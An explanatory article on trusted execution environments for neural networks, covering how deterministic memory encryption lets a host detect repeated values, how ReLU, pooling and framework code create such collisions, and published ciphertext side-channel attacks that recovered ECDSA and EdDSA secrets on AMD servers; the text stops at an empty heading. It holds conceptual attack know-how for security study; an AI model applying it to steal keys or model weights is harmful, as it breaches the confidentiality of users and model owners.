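# Trusted execution environments and neural networks: how encrypted memory leaks from fully and partly shielded models

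## How trusted execution environments protect a neural network

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that keeps the code and data inside it out of reach of the machine's operating system and owner. Firms use TEEs to run something secret on a machine that somebody else controls, such as a rented server in a data centre or a customer's device. A trained neural network is often secret because its weights, the numbers set during training, can come from private data and be expensive to compute. On an ordinary machine, anyone with administrator rights can copy the weights out of memory. Users' inputs, which may be medical images or private messages, pass through the same memory.

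### Layers, weights and activation functions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list, and Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, a 2024 paper on the theft of weights from TEEs, write the operation as

f(x) = σ(θx + b)

where x is the input list, θ a matrix of multipliers, b a list of offsets and σ an activation function. They use the word "weight" for θ and b together, which is convenient, since training sets both. The lists that pass from one layer to the next are the network's intermediate outputs.

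In their example, the last layer sorts images of digits into 0, 1 and 2. Its rows of θ for the three digits are (−1.14, 0.75), (1.33, 0.75) and (0, 0.75), and each row has an offset of 1. If the previous layer outputs (2, 1), the row for digit 0 gives −1.14 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 1 = −0.53, and the rows for 1 and 2 give 4.41 and 1.75.

The activation function then transforms these sums nonlinearly. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could separate its classes only by straight lines. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so −0.53 becomes 0. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so −0.53 becomes about 0.37. Softmax takes the whole list of numbers, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by the total of the results, so the resulting shares add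 up to 1. For the three sums above, the shares are 0.7, 92.8 and 6.5 per cent. These are the network's confidence scores, and the class with the highest score, here the digit 1, is the predicted label.

### Isolation, encryption and attestation

Inside a TEE, the processor checks each access to protected memory and blocks those that come from outside, even from the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. But someone with physical access to the computer can bypass the processor and read the memory chips or the wires that lead to them. Wilke, in a dissertation on the current generation of TEEs, explains that access restrictions protect against software attacks and memory encryption protects against physical ones. The encryption hardware sits between the processor and the DRAM, the computer's main memory, and encrypts and decrypts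 data as it moves between them. According to *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025), unencrypted values exist only on the processor chip, in its registers and caches.

These protections help the owner of a network only if the owner can verify that the distant machine has a TEE and what program runs in it. Remote attestation provides this check. The TEE produces a report that contains a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and data it has loaded, along with the version of the hardware and its security patches. The owner compares the hash with the expected one, and sends the weights only after the hashes match and the two sides have set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. Users can run the same check before they send their inputs.

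Users of a trusted execution environment have to trust its manufacturer. For Intel's products, Kisand and Randmets write, this means assuming that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel takes part honestly in attestation. They add that the inner workings of Intel's chips are almost completely opaque, so outsiders can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain.

### White-box and black-box access

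Security researchers speak of white-box access when an attacker sees a model's weights, and of black-box access when the attacker sees only its answers. The owner of an unprotected machine has white-box access to every network that runs on it. Shielding is supposed to reduce this to black-box access in a strict sense, the predicted label and nothing else. The hardware delivers only half of that. A TEE hides weights and intermediate outputs, but the people who write the program inside it choose what it sends back, and a service that returns confidence scores gives them away however good the encryption is. (Terms vary here. Yuan and colleagues point out that earlier papers on membership inference call a model "black-box" even when it returns its confidence scores.)

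The label-only restriction matters most for model stealing, in which an attacker builds a surrogate, a model that does the same task as the victim model. An attacker with white-box access can copy the weights, but one with black-box access must send queries, record the answers and train the surrogate to reproduce them. Confidence scores make this easier. In the digit example, the surrogate can learn from the three percentages that the image is a 1 and that it looks more like a 2 than a 0, whereas a bare label shows only that it is a 1. According to Yuan and colleagues, citing earlier work, an attacker who receives only labels gets little more than a labelled dataset, and stealing the model takes almost as much effort as training a new network from scratch. The queries must also cover every class that the victim model can predict, which is hard if the classes are diseases and the images are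 private.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given example, such as a patient's scan, was in the victim's training data. Existing attacks mostly use confidence scores, intermediate outputs or gradients (the rates at which the network's error changes with each weight). Labels alone still seem to give the attacker some information, though Yuan and colleagues conclude that they give none. Suppose a network labels all of its training examples correctly and 80 per cent of new ones. If members and non-members are equally common, an attacker who knows the right answers and guesses "member" whenever the network is correct will be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Label-only access makes membership inference harder, and how much harder depends on how closely the network has memorised its training data.

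White-box access also helps attackers who want to sabotage a network. Flipping a few well-chosen bits in the network's weights can reduce it to random guessing, but an attacker needs the weights to compute the gradients used to find those bits.

### Enclaves and protected virtual machines

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of one process. The programmer divides an application in two and puts the sensitive part in an enclave, a protected region that the rest of the application can enter only through declared calls. The newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and applications: AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

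| TEE | What it protects | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a process (an enclave) | Xeon server processors; formerly also Core |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine (a trust domain) | Xeon, generally from the 5th Gen Scalable series |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | EPYC, from the third generation (2021) |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (a realm) | Armv9-A designs with the realm extension, which Arm announced in 2021 |

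TDX is more convenient than SGX, but it requires trusting more code. Intel says most applications need no changes to run under TDX, whereas an SGX application must be divided into two parts. An SGX enclave, however, can be small enough to audit. Kisand and Randmets observe that a typical TDX machine contains a Linux kernel, ordinary user programs and many third-party libraries. They add that, unlike an SGX enclave, it has no standard file listing every message it may exchange with the outside.

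AMD added its protections in stages. According to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides, the original SEV keeps memory confidential, SEV-ES extends this to the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP adds integrity protection, which is meant to stop a malicious hypervisor from tampering with the guest's memory. The hypervisor remains in all of these schemes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making It Easier To Build Platforms That Support Confidential Computing* notes that it can still create, schedule and destroy a virtual machine in an Arm realm. An attacker who controls the hypervisor therefore still decides when the protected code runs and stops. Arm now advertises realms as a way to isolate AI models and their data, and says the protection can extend from the processor to accelerators.

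Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors with the 11th generation in 2021, so new personal computers no longer have it, but Intel's server processors still support it. Intel's March 2026 list of supported processors includes the 3rd to 5th generations of Xeon Scalable, Xeon 6, and the Xeon Max, D and E series, and an Intel support article last reviewed in June 2026 adds Xeon 6+. The maximum enclave memory ranges from half a gigabyte on the Xeon E to 512 GB per socket on the larger server chips.

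That upper figure is fairly new. Before the 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable processors, the limit was 256 MB, less than the 400 MB that a network of 100 million 32-bit weights occupies. Intel explains that the old Memory Encryption Engine relied on a tree of check values with a part fixed on the chip, which limited how far enclave memory could grow. Intel replaced the engine with AES-XTS, an encryption scheme that needs no such tree.

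Whole networks now fit inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and running every layer there is called whole-model shielding. This still slows the network down, so some designers prefer partial shielding, which keeps some layers or weights inside the TEE and leaves the rest on an unprotected processor, usually a graphics chip.

### The host as attacker, and what the vendors promise

The attacker is the host, meaning the untrusted operating system, the hypervisor or the machine's owner. In Yuan and colleagues' fairly standard description, the host has full system privileges and can see the encrypted content and address of each write to memory, through software on AMD SEV or with a probe on the memory bus (the wires between processor and DRAM) on SGX. It cannot decrypt anything, alter the protected program, or directly see the network's inputs, structure or weights. Kisand and Randmets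 describe a host with more control over timing, which can interrupt an enclave after every instruction. They advise developers to assume that the host observes the location of every read and write.

Only some studies assume that the attacker also has physical access to the hardware. The difficulty of getting it depends on where the network runs. An intruder would struggle to reach a cloud server, but the cloud company's technicians would not, and a customer who buys a device with a network inside has physical access from the first day.

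Vendors guarantee less than the usual one-line description of a TEE suggests. AMD (2020) warned at the start of its white paper on SEV-SNP that each description in it is a goal and not a guarantee. The paper's threat table marks which attacks each version of SEV addresses, and is reproduced by Rust Digger, an index of open-source software packages. No version is marked as addressing cache monitoring, the tracking of page accesses or the reading of performance counters. In *TDXRay* (2026), a response to research on tracing memory accesses, AMD still called the techniques known and out of scope, and advised developers to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

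AMD and Intel also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. In 2025 researchers showed that they could compromise server TEEs with a device placed on the memory bus. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel said that its AES-XTS encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against such attacks, and that it had stated this exclusion in 2021. It pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons that helps against some of these attacks, and told customers to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), issued after researchers extended one of the attacks to newer memory. Arm has published less about physical attacks, but a slide deck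 by Arm (2022) describes memory encryption as mainly a defence against reboot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine to read what is left in memory.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The objection is fair for the older SGX, because Kisand and Randmets list protection against physical attackers among its aims, and its memory encryption engine detected an attacker who replayed stale data into memory. The newer hardware no longer makes that check, so both sides have a point. The practical danger is that a buyer will read a description of the old SGX and assume that a current server offers the same protection.

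### Side channels and the case for matrix arithmetic

A side channel lets an attacker learn a secret from how a program runs, without seeing the secret or the program's output. Kisand and Randmets give the example of a program that takes a salary database ordered by name and sorts it by salary. A host that sees only which memory locations the program accesses can follow each record to its new position and learn roughly who earns more than whom, without decrypting any salaries. A program that averages a list leaks information about the list's length, because a longer list takes longer to process. Such leaks arise when a secret determines which branch a program takes, how many times a loop repeats, or which table entry the program reads. They also arise when an instruction such as integer division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Constant-time code is code that avoids all of these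 behaviors.

Matrix arithmetic seems naturally constant-time. To compute θx, the processor multiplies each entry in the first row of θ by the matching entry of x, adds up the products and moves on to the next row. The digit layer above has three rows of two entries, so it always takes six multiplications, in the same order and at the same addresses. A host that records every instruction and address therefore gets the same recording for any set of weights. Yuan and colleagues report that this is why researchers believed a network's weights were safe inside a TEE, even after side channels had exposed the secrets of other shielded programs.

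The belief was reasonable, but it applies only to the values of the weights. The length of each loop depends on the size of the layer, so it can reveal the network's structure, and Yuan and colleagues cite attacks that recover the structure from cache activity. The belief also fails for networks that skip part of the computation depending on the input.

Whether a function runs in constant time depends on its compiled code, not its formula. Kisand and Randmets show a small function that chooses between two numbers safely when compiled alone. When a programmer reuses it for floating-point numbers, a compiler turns the choice into a visible jump. ReLU makes the same kind of choice, between z and zero, so somebody has to check the machine code of each version.

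The instructions and memory addresses used by a perfectly constant-time network don't depend on its weights, but the values it writes to memory do. Only encryption protects those values, and in most large-memory TEEs the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

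## Why encrypted memory still shows when a value repeats

The first SGX processors did not have this weakness. They kept a counter for each 64-byte line of enclave memory and raised it whenever the processor wrote that line out to DRAM. The counter went into the encryption, so the same data at the same address gave a different ciphertext after every write. In simplified form, the processor computed

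c = v ⊕ E(a, n)

where v is the data, a its address, n the current count, and E(a, n) a string of random-looking bits that the processor makes from a, n and a secret key. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110.

This is safe only if the count never returns to an earlier value at the same address. If it did, two ciphertexts would share the same E(a, n), and XORing them would cancel it, leaving c₁ ⊕ c₂ = v₁ ⊕ v₂. Anyone who held both could then see which bits of the data had changed. The counters sat in ordinary memory, where an attacker might restore an old one, so SGX guarded them with the integrity tree that limited the size of its enclave memory. Each node in the tree holds a check on several nodes below it.

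Counters take up space. The largest Xeon servers protect 512 GB per socket, which is about 8.6 billion lines of 64 bytes. An 8-byte counter for each line would take 64 GB. If each node of the tree covered eight below it, the tree would add about 9 GB more, with 8 GB for the first level, 1 GB for the next, and so on.

Counters take up space and also add delay, because the processor has to check each one against the chain of nodes above it before trusting it. Each time memory grows eightfold, either the chain gains a level or the part on the chip has to grow. Going from 256 MB to 512 GB is a factor of 2,048, or nearly four more levels. Yuan and colleagues cite both space and delay as the reason large-memory TEEs do without counters.

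Another way to make ciphertext vary is to let the encryption of each block depend on the block before it. *CIPHERSTEAL*, a 2025 paper by Yuan, Liu and colleagues on the theft of users' inputs, explains that this chaining does not suit memory, because programs read and write memory in any order and a change to one number would force the processor to re-encrypt everything after it. That leaves only the data, the address and the key to determine the ciphertext. According to the same paper, AMD SEV, Intel TDX, Arm CCA and SGX on Ice Lake servers (the 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable processors) encrypt memory this way.

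### The encryption formula

These processors divide memory into blocks of 16 bytes and encrypt each block separately. For a block with data v at physical address a, the ciphertext is

c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

P is AES encryption with a secret key that stays the same while the protected program runs. T, the tweak function, turns the address into a 16-byte mask. The processor XORs the mask into the data, encrypts the result, and XORs the same mask into the ciphertext.

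Repeats are visible because writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes v₁ to address a, later writes v₂ to the same address, and v₁ = v₂. The mask m = T(a) depends only on the address, so it is the same both times, and v₁ ⊕ m = v₂ ⊕ m. P gives equal outputs for equal inputs, and XORing m into both outputs keeps them equal, so c₁ = c₂.

Conversely, if c₁ = c₂, then XORing m into both gives P(v₁ ⊕ m) = P(v₂ ⊕ m). P must be reversible for the processor to decrypt, so it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Hence v₁ = v₂, and an unchanged ciphertext means that the block holds the same data as before.

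The host can compare the ciphertexts at one address from any two moments, however far apart. If they run c, c′, c, the block has gone back to its earlier contents. If the host knows what a block held at one moment, it can recognise those contents at that address until the key changes. Programs often fill fresh memory with zeros before they use it, so zero is the value a host is most likely to know.

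The values themselves stay hidden. AES scrambles the whole block, so changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the ciphertext. A host that sees the ciphertext change cannot tell whether a number went from 0.35 to 0.36 or to 900.

The encryption also hides when two addresses hold the same value, because their masks differ and the ciphertexts look unrelated. Without masks, the host could search all of memory for copies of one block, and the blank areas of a stored picture would appear as a patch of identical ciphertext blocks.

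An unchanged ciphertext could mean that the program wrote the same value again or that it wrote nothing, so to record a repeat, the host must also learn that a write took place, for instance from the addresses on the memory bus. Constant-time code makes this easier because a network that performs the same writes in the same order on every run produces recordings that line up. Yuan and colleagues warn that recordings from programs with varying control flow may not.

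*Cipherfix*, a 2023 paper on protecting existing software, reports that *constant-time* code, the standard defence against side channels, does not stop this leak. Researchers first demonstrated the leak on cryptographic keys, which are an easy case. If a program sets a number in memory to 0 and then adds the bits of a key to it one at a time, the ciphertext changes only when the added bit is 1, so each observation reveals one bit of the key. In a neural network, what the host sees is much less directly related to the secret.

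### A running sum

A collision is a write that leaves the ciphertext at its address unchanged. The trace of one run of the network is a sequence with a 1 for each collision and a 0 for each write that changes the ciphertext.

Suppose one unit of a layer has the weights 0.5, −1.3, 0.8 and 0.25, and receives the inputs 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.2. The program sets a location in memory to 0, multiplies each input by its weight, and adds the products to that location one by one.

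| Step | Product | Stored sum | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 × (−1.3) = 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 |

The trace is 0, 1, 1, 0. The host learns that the second and third products were zero, or too small to change the stored sum. It cannot tell whether the input or the weight caused this, but trained weights are rarely exactly zero unless someone has deliberately set them to zero, so the inputs are the more likely cause.

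The weights −1.3 and 0.8 do not affect this trace, because the inputs they multiply are zero. The trace therefore reveals more about the inputs than about this layer's weights. In a later layer, however, the inputs are the previous layer's outputs, and the previous layer's weights help determine which of them are zero.

The example also assumes that the program writes the sum to memory after each addition. A program that keeps the sum in a register and writes only the final 0.65 leaves one record instead of four.

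### A ReLU unit

In the digit classifier, the row for the digit 0 has θ = (−1.14, 0.75) and b = 1. Yuan and colleagues apply a sigmoid to the row's output, but the leak is easier to see with ReLU. As before, the input (2, 1) gives −0.53, which ReLU turns into 0. The input (3, 1) gives −3.42 + 0.75 + 1 = −1.67, which ReLU also turns into 0. If the program stores both results at the same address, the second write is a collision.

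Each zero gives the host an inequality. Writing θ₁ and θ₂ for the two multipliers, it learns that

2θ₁ + θ₂ + b ≤ 0

3θ₁ + θ₂ + b ≤ 0

The collision proves only that the two outputs were equal. But the inputs differ only in their first entry, so two positive outputs could be equal only if θ₁ were exactly zero. Otherwise, both outputs must be zero. If the program cleared the memory beforehand, the host already knows the ciphertext for zero at that address and doesn't need this inference.

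More inputs narrow the weights further. The input (1, 1) gives 0.61, so the stored value is not zero and the host learns that θ₁ + θ₂ + b > 0. Together with the first inequality, this means θ₁ is negative and θ₂ + b is between one and two times |θ₁|. The inputs (1.5, 1) and (1.6, 1) give 0.04 and −0.074, which narrows the ratio of θ₂ + b to |θ₁| to between 1.5 and 1.6. The true ratio is 1.75 / 1.14, or about 1.54.

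The host can never find the scale of the weights this way, because making θ and b ten times larger would leave every zero where it is. The row defines a straight line through the space of inputs, and a zero shows which side of the line an input lies on. The inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) lie at distances of about 0.39 and 1.22 from the line. Their sums, −0.53 and −1.67, reflect this difference, but ReLU replaces both with zero before the program writes anything.

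An attacker may not need the scale, because a network with this row ten times larger and the next layer's matching weights ten times smaller would give the same answers. The experiments on stealing weights therefore try to build a model that does the same job rather than recover each weight.

A real attack is much harder than this exercise, in which the host knows the inputs and which record belongs to which unit. In the basic setting of *HyperTheft*, the attacker doesn't know either of these or the network's structure, and has only a long string of 1s and 0s from the network.

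### Other sources of repeated values

Yuan and colleagues found many collisions in neural networks and traced them by hand, mainly to the nonlinear functions. They had expected few, because a 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion bit patterns and two patterns picked at random will almost never match. *Side Channel Analysis for AI Infrastructures* (Yuan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, names two conditions that must both hold. The program must write to the same address repeatedly, and the values it writes must often be identical.

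Loops meet the first condition. Multiplying θx row by row uses two nested loops, and for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the body of the inner loop runs a million times. If the code stores each partial sum, it writes 1,000 times to each of 1,000 addresses.

ReLU meets the second condition by turning every negative number into zero. The sigmoid also produces repeats, because its curve is nearly flat for large inputs and computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number cannot represent anything between roughly 0.99999994 and 1, so the sigmoid of any number above about 17 is stored as exactly 1, and an observer cannot tell an input of 20 from an input of 30. Near zero, 32-bit numbers lie much closer together, so the sigmoid of −20, about 0.000000002, is stored as a different number from the even smaller sigmoid of −30. Similarly, when one class is far ahead of the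 rest, its softmax output rounds to 1, while the other outputs remain small and distinct.

Limited precision can cause repeats even without an activation function. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a stored sum of 1,000 leaves it unchanged. A collision in a running sum therefore does not quite prove that a product was zero.

(Equality here means equality of every bit. Floating-point arithmetic has a positive and a negative zero, which are equal as numbers but have different bit patterns, so writing one over the other changes the ciphertext.)

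Pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches of it, can leak as well. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each patch. Suppose a program goes through the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and stores the largest so far after each one. It writes 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The host sees two collisions at the end and learns that neither of the last two values exceeded the second.

Some leaks come from routines that many layers share. Yuan and colleagues single out cascade_sum, a PyTorch function that adds numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Different kinds of layers call it, so networks with quite different structures can produce collisions in the same code.

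The ReLU example applies less well to many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because they use smoother activation functions such as GELU. GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 and −2 into about −0.05, so most negative inputs produce distinct values and the network has fewer exact zeros to leak. These transformers still use softmax and the shared routines, and *HyperTheft* and *CIPHERSTEAL* both report usable traces from vision transformers, which process images. Neither paper measures how much of the signal comes from each source.

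A single record also contains little information. In an image network, one stored number typically summarises a small region of the picture. A region of 3 × 3 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible appearances, which the record divides into only two groups. The stored numbers depend on the weights as well as the image, so the trace mixes information about both. An attacker therefore has to rely on many records, and one execution can produce millions.

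### Collisions in PyTorch, TensorFlow, TVM and Glow

When a program writes to memory depends on the software that runs the network, and can't be worked out from a layer's formula alone. PyTorch and TensorFlow are interpreters, which build each layer from basic operations while the network runs. TVM and Glow are compilers, which translate the network into machine code beforehand.

To find the leaks in all four, Yuan and colleagues ran networks on different inputs and checked whether the collisions at each address changed. Because the addresses stay the same from run to run, this method identifies records that depend on the input. The claim that records also depend on the weights is based on a further argument, that different weights would also change the stored values.

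| Software | Where the collisions occur | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | Almost every layer | Activation and pooling results written to memory that starts at zero |
| TVM | Mostly steps that rearrange data in memory | Zeros from ReLU copied to memory that starts at zero |
| PyTorch | Convolution, matrix multiplication and pooling; gradient code during training | Basic operations, such as sums and copies, that handle repeated values |
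| TensorFlow | General matrix-multiplication routines | As in PyTorch |

Glow is the simplest case. Its compiled code adds the offset to a sum, replaces a negative result with zero, and writes the result to an output area that the program has already filled with zeros. Every negative sum therefore writes zero over zero, which causes a collision on the first write, so the host needs no earlier run for comparison. Because the write instruction runs in a loop, it can leak thousands of records.

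TVM often merges a convolution and the ReLU that follows it into one function. According to Yuan and colleagues, the output area then holds the convolution's results, which contain fewer zeros, so there are far fewer collisions. But the machine code they print for the merged function labels its destination as memory that starts at zero. A ReLU zero should still cause a collision there, so their explanation seems incomplete.

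The zeros don't disappear. TVM often rearranges data in memory to speed up later steps, and whenever it copies a zero into memory already set to zero, the ciphertext stays the same. Merging two operations moved much of the leak to another part of the program.

Yuan and colleagues found fewer collisions in PyTorch and TensorFlow than in the compiled networks. They attribute this to the compilers' tighter use of memory, which causes more writes to the same addresses. The interpreters also add noise. PyTorch can split work between several threads, whose order varies from run to run, so some of its collisions are unrelated to the input.

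Their comparison of the two interpreters is less certain. Attacks on ordinary forward runs worked better against PyTorch, which the researchers attribute to its higher memory use and the additional writes this involves. But using more memory does not by itself produce more collisions, because a collision requires a second write to the same address. Extra writes to fresh, uncleared addresses would add nothing to the trace.

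TensorFlow leaked more than PyTorch during the backward pass, when a network in training computes its gradients. PyTorch deletes its record of the computation as it goes, while TensorFlow keeps a fixed one, and Yuan and colleagues think this explains the difference. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from how well the attacks succeeded and do not report how many collisions each design produced.

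*HyperTheft* adds results for Glow and for PyTorch versions 1.7, 1.10, 1.13 and 2.1. The attack worked against all of them, so *HyperTheft* concludes that the leak presumably comes from the design of neural networks and not from a mistake in one program. This is right about where the zeros come from, but the differences between Glow and TVM suggest that software still strongly affects how many of them a host can see.

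### Caches and 16-byte blocks

Two hardware features hide part of this signal, the first of which is the cache. When a program writes a number, the number normally goes into a cache on the processor chip, and the processor encrypts it only when moving it out to DRAM. If the program overwrites the number before then, the earlier value never reaches encrypted memory.

In the running-sum example, the location might stay in the cache until the program finishes all four additions. The value in DRAM would then change only once, from 0 to 0.65. The trace would shrink from 0, 1, 1, 0 to a single 0, and the host would learn nothing about the two zero products.

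For the smaller networks in the four software frameworks, Yuan and colleagues simulated the host's view with a tool that records each write as the program executes it. The recording therefore includes repeats that might have stayed in the cache and never reached memory. It fairly represents what a host could see if it observed encrypted memory after every instruction, but overstates what a host could see if it looked less often.

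The second feature is the 16-byte block size. Each block holds four 32-bit numbers, which the processor encrypts together. If three of the numbers repeat and the fourth changes, the entire ciphertext changes and the host records a 0.

For a rough sense of the loss, suppose that four neighbouring outputs share a block, that each is zero half the time, and that they are independent of one another and of the previous run. One output is zero in two successive runs with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. All four are zero in both runs with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. A host that could watch the four outputs separately would see an average of one repeated zero per run, while a host that sees only the finished block would wait an average of 256 runs for a collision. That collision would reveal more than a single repeated zero, since it gives the signs of four sums for two different inputs.

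The 1/256 figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If each output were zero 90 per cent of the time, the chance of a whole block repeating would be about 43 per cent. Neighbouring outputs in an image network also tend to be zero together, because neighbouring pixels look alike. In the extreme case where all four are always zero at the same time, the block repeats as often as a single output, with probability 1/4. If the program clears the memory before each run, as in the Glow example, only the current outputs have to be zero, so the probability rises from 1/256 to 1/16.

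Smaller number formats can make collisions both less and more likely. A block holds eight 16-bit numbers or sixteen 8-bit ones, so more values have to repeat at the same time. Under the toy assumptions, the chance of a collision falls to 1 in 65,536 for eight numbers and about 1 in 4.3 billion for sixteen. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so nonzero numbers will repeat much more often than at 32 bits, and the toy calculation leaves those repeats out.

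Block size matters much less if the host can check the ciphertext after every write. When a program writes one 32-bit number, the other three in the block stay the same, so the ciphertext changes only if that number does. The Glow and TVM code printed in *CIPHERSTEAL* writes one number at a time. If code instead uses vector instructions, which write four or more numbers at once, even a host that stops the program after each instruction can tell only whether the whole group has repeated.

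## Attacks on real machines and who can read the ciphertext

Deterministic encryption leaks only to someone who can read the ciphertext, and who can do that depends on the platform. Wilke (2025) explains in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* that AMD's SEV-SNP stops the host from writing to a protected virtual machine's memory but lets the host's software read the ciphertext. Intel's SGX and TDX stop the host from doing either. A malicious hypervisor can therefore collect ciphertext on an AMD server, while collecting it on an Intel server requires access to the memory hardware.

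The best-documented attacks on real machines target cryptographic keys. A key is an easier target than a neural network, but attacking either requires a record of which ciphertext blocks change and when.

### How a conditional swap leaks a key bit

Cryptographic code often has to swap two numbers or leave them alone, depending on one bit of a secret key. An ordinary "if" would leak the bit through the path the program takes, so constant-time code performs the same steps in both cases. It computes

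x = (a ⊕ b) AND m

where a and b are the two numbers and m is a mask, which is all zeros if the key bit is 0 and all ones if it is 1. AND gives a 1 only where both strings have a 1. The program then writes a ⊕ x over a, and b ⊕ x over b.

If a = 1100 and b = 1010, then a ⊕ b = 0110. When the key bit is 0, x is 0000 and the program writes 1100 over 1100, so the ciphertext stays the same and the host records a collision. When the key bit is 1, x is 0110 and the program writes 1010 over 1100, so the ciphertext changes. If the host writes 1 for each collision and 0 for each change, its record is the key with every bit flipped. The program runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses for either key bit.

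AMD (2022) used this operation as the worked example in its guidance for programmers on visible ciphertext. Researchers had already used the leak to steal keys from AMD processors.

### CipherLeaks and the saved registers

*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described the ciphertext side channel as a previously unexplored weakness and demonstrated it on a single page of memory. Whenever a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, an AMD processor saves the machine's registers in encrypted memory. The save area stays at the same physical address for the life of the virtual machine, so a given block of register values always produces the same ciphertext there.

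The attack uses a dictionary that pairs ciphertexts with known values. The firmware that starts the virtual machine is usually public, so the host can infer what number a register holds at certain moments, such as when a loop is counting upwards. The host records the ciphertext and can identify the number when the same ciphertext reappears. According to Wilke, the researchers learned the ciphertexts for every value from 0 to 128 in the register that functions use to return their results. They then watched OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, fetch a secret key in pieces through a function call, and looked up each piece in the dictionary.

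They needed only a small part of that dictionary. The attack's website, *What is CIPHERLEAKs?*, reports that the values 0 to 31 were enough to recover a private key for RSA, an encryption and signature scheme, and that 0 and 1 were enough for ECDSA, another signature scheme. It reports 100 per cent accuracy for both.

In ECDSA the stolen secret was the nonce k, a random number that the program picks afresh for each signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with

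s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where d is the private key, h a hash of the signed message and n a public constant. Multiplying by k and rearranging gives

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod n

so anyone who knows the message and learns k for one signature can compute the private key.

AMD rated the flaw medium severity and listed the first three generations of its EPYC server processors as affected. It released a fix only for third-generation processors running SEV-SNP. The fix obscures the registers with a changing random value before saving them. For earlier processors, AMD recommended following security best practices.

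### The 2022 study of the rest of memory

AMD's fix covered only the register save area. In 2022 a group that included Li and Wilke showed that the rest of a protected virtual machine's memory leaked too. Linux, running inside the virtual machine, also saves a program's registers each time it interrupts the program, but it writes them to ordinary memory, where AMD's random value does not apply.

In *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, Li, Wilke and colleagues ran three attacks on a third-generation EPYC server. In each, the hypervisor made chosen memory pages temporarily unavailable. The victim paused whenever it tried to access one of them, which gave the host time to read the ciphertext.

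| Target | What the host read | Runs | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA key of an Nginx web server | Registers saved by Linux | 50 | Nonce recovered with 89.1% average accuracy | 8.5 seconds |
| ECDSA in OpenSSL, on the curve that Bitcoin uses | Small variables in the program's own memory | 50 | Complete nonce in 92% of runs | 1.2 seconds, after finding the code |
| EdDSA key of an OpenSSH server | A buffer before and after each conditional swap | 500 | Complete signing secret in 86% of runs | 7.9 seconds |

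The attack on the web server is less complete than the other two. If 89.1 per cent is the share of bits recovered correctly, about 42 of the nonce's 384 bits would be wrong in an average run, and the attacker would have to correct them or wait for a better run. But the server signs something for every new visitor, so the attacker can trigger as many signatures as needed by opening connections.

In the OpenSSH attack, the host used only collisions because the buffer held numbers too varied for a dictionary. It compared the buffer's ciphertext before and after each swap, without learning what any number was. These comparisons give the same kind of record as a network's trace. Of the 70 failed runs, seven failed because the host had located the wrong code, and Li, Wilke and colleagues think most of the others failed because it had misjudged where the buffer was. The main difficulty was therefore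 finding where to look, which is harder for a network with millions of writes.

Their list of vulnerable libraries includes OpenSSL, WolfSSL, GnuTLS, OpenSSH and libgcrypt. The researchers told AMD about the wider problem in August 2021. AMD acknowledged it, helped them develop software countermeasures and published guidance in May 2022. In the guidance, AMD concedes that a malicious hypervisor, or someone who monitors the wires between processor and memory, may be able to deduce information about a guest's data. AMD says how much they learn depends heavily on the guest's software. Tenable's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2021-46744*, also gives this wider leak a medium rating.

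AMD's advice left the fix to the developers of the program running in the virtual machine. This is manageable for a few cryptographic routines but harder for a neural network, where repeated values are spread through the whole program.

### Later attacks by software

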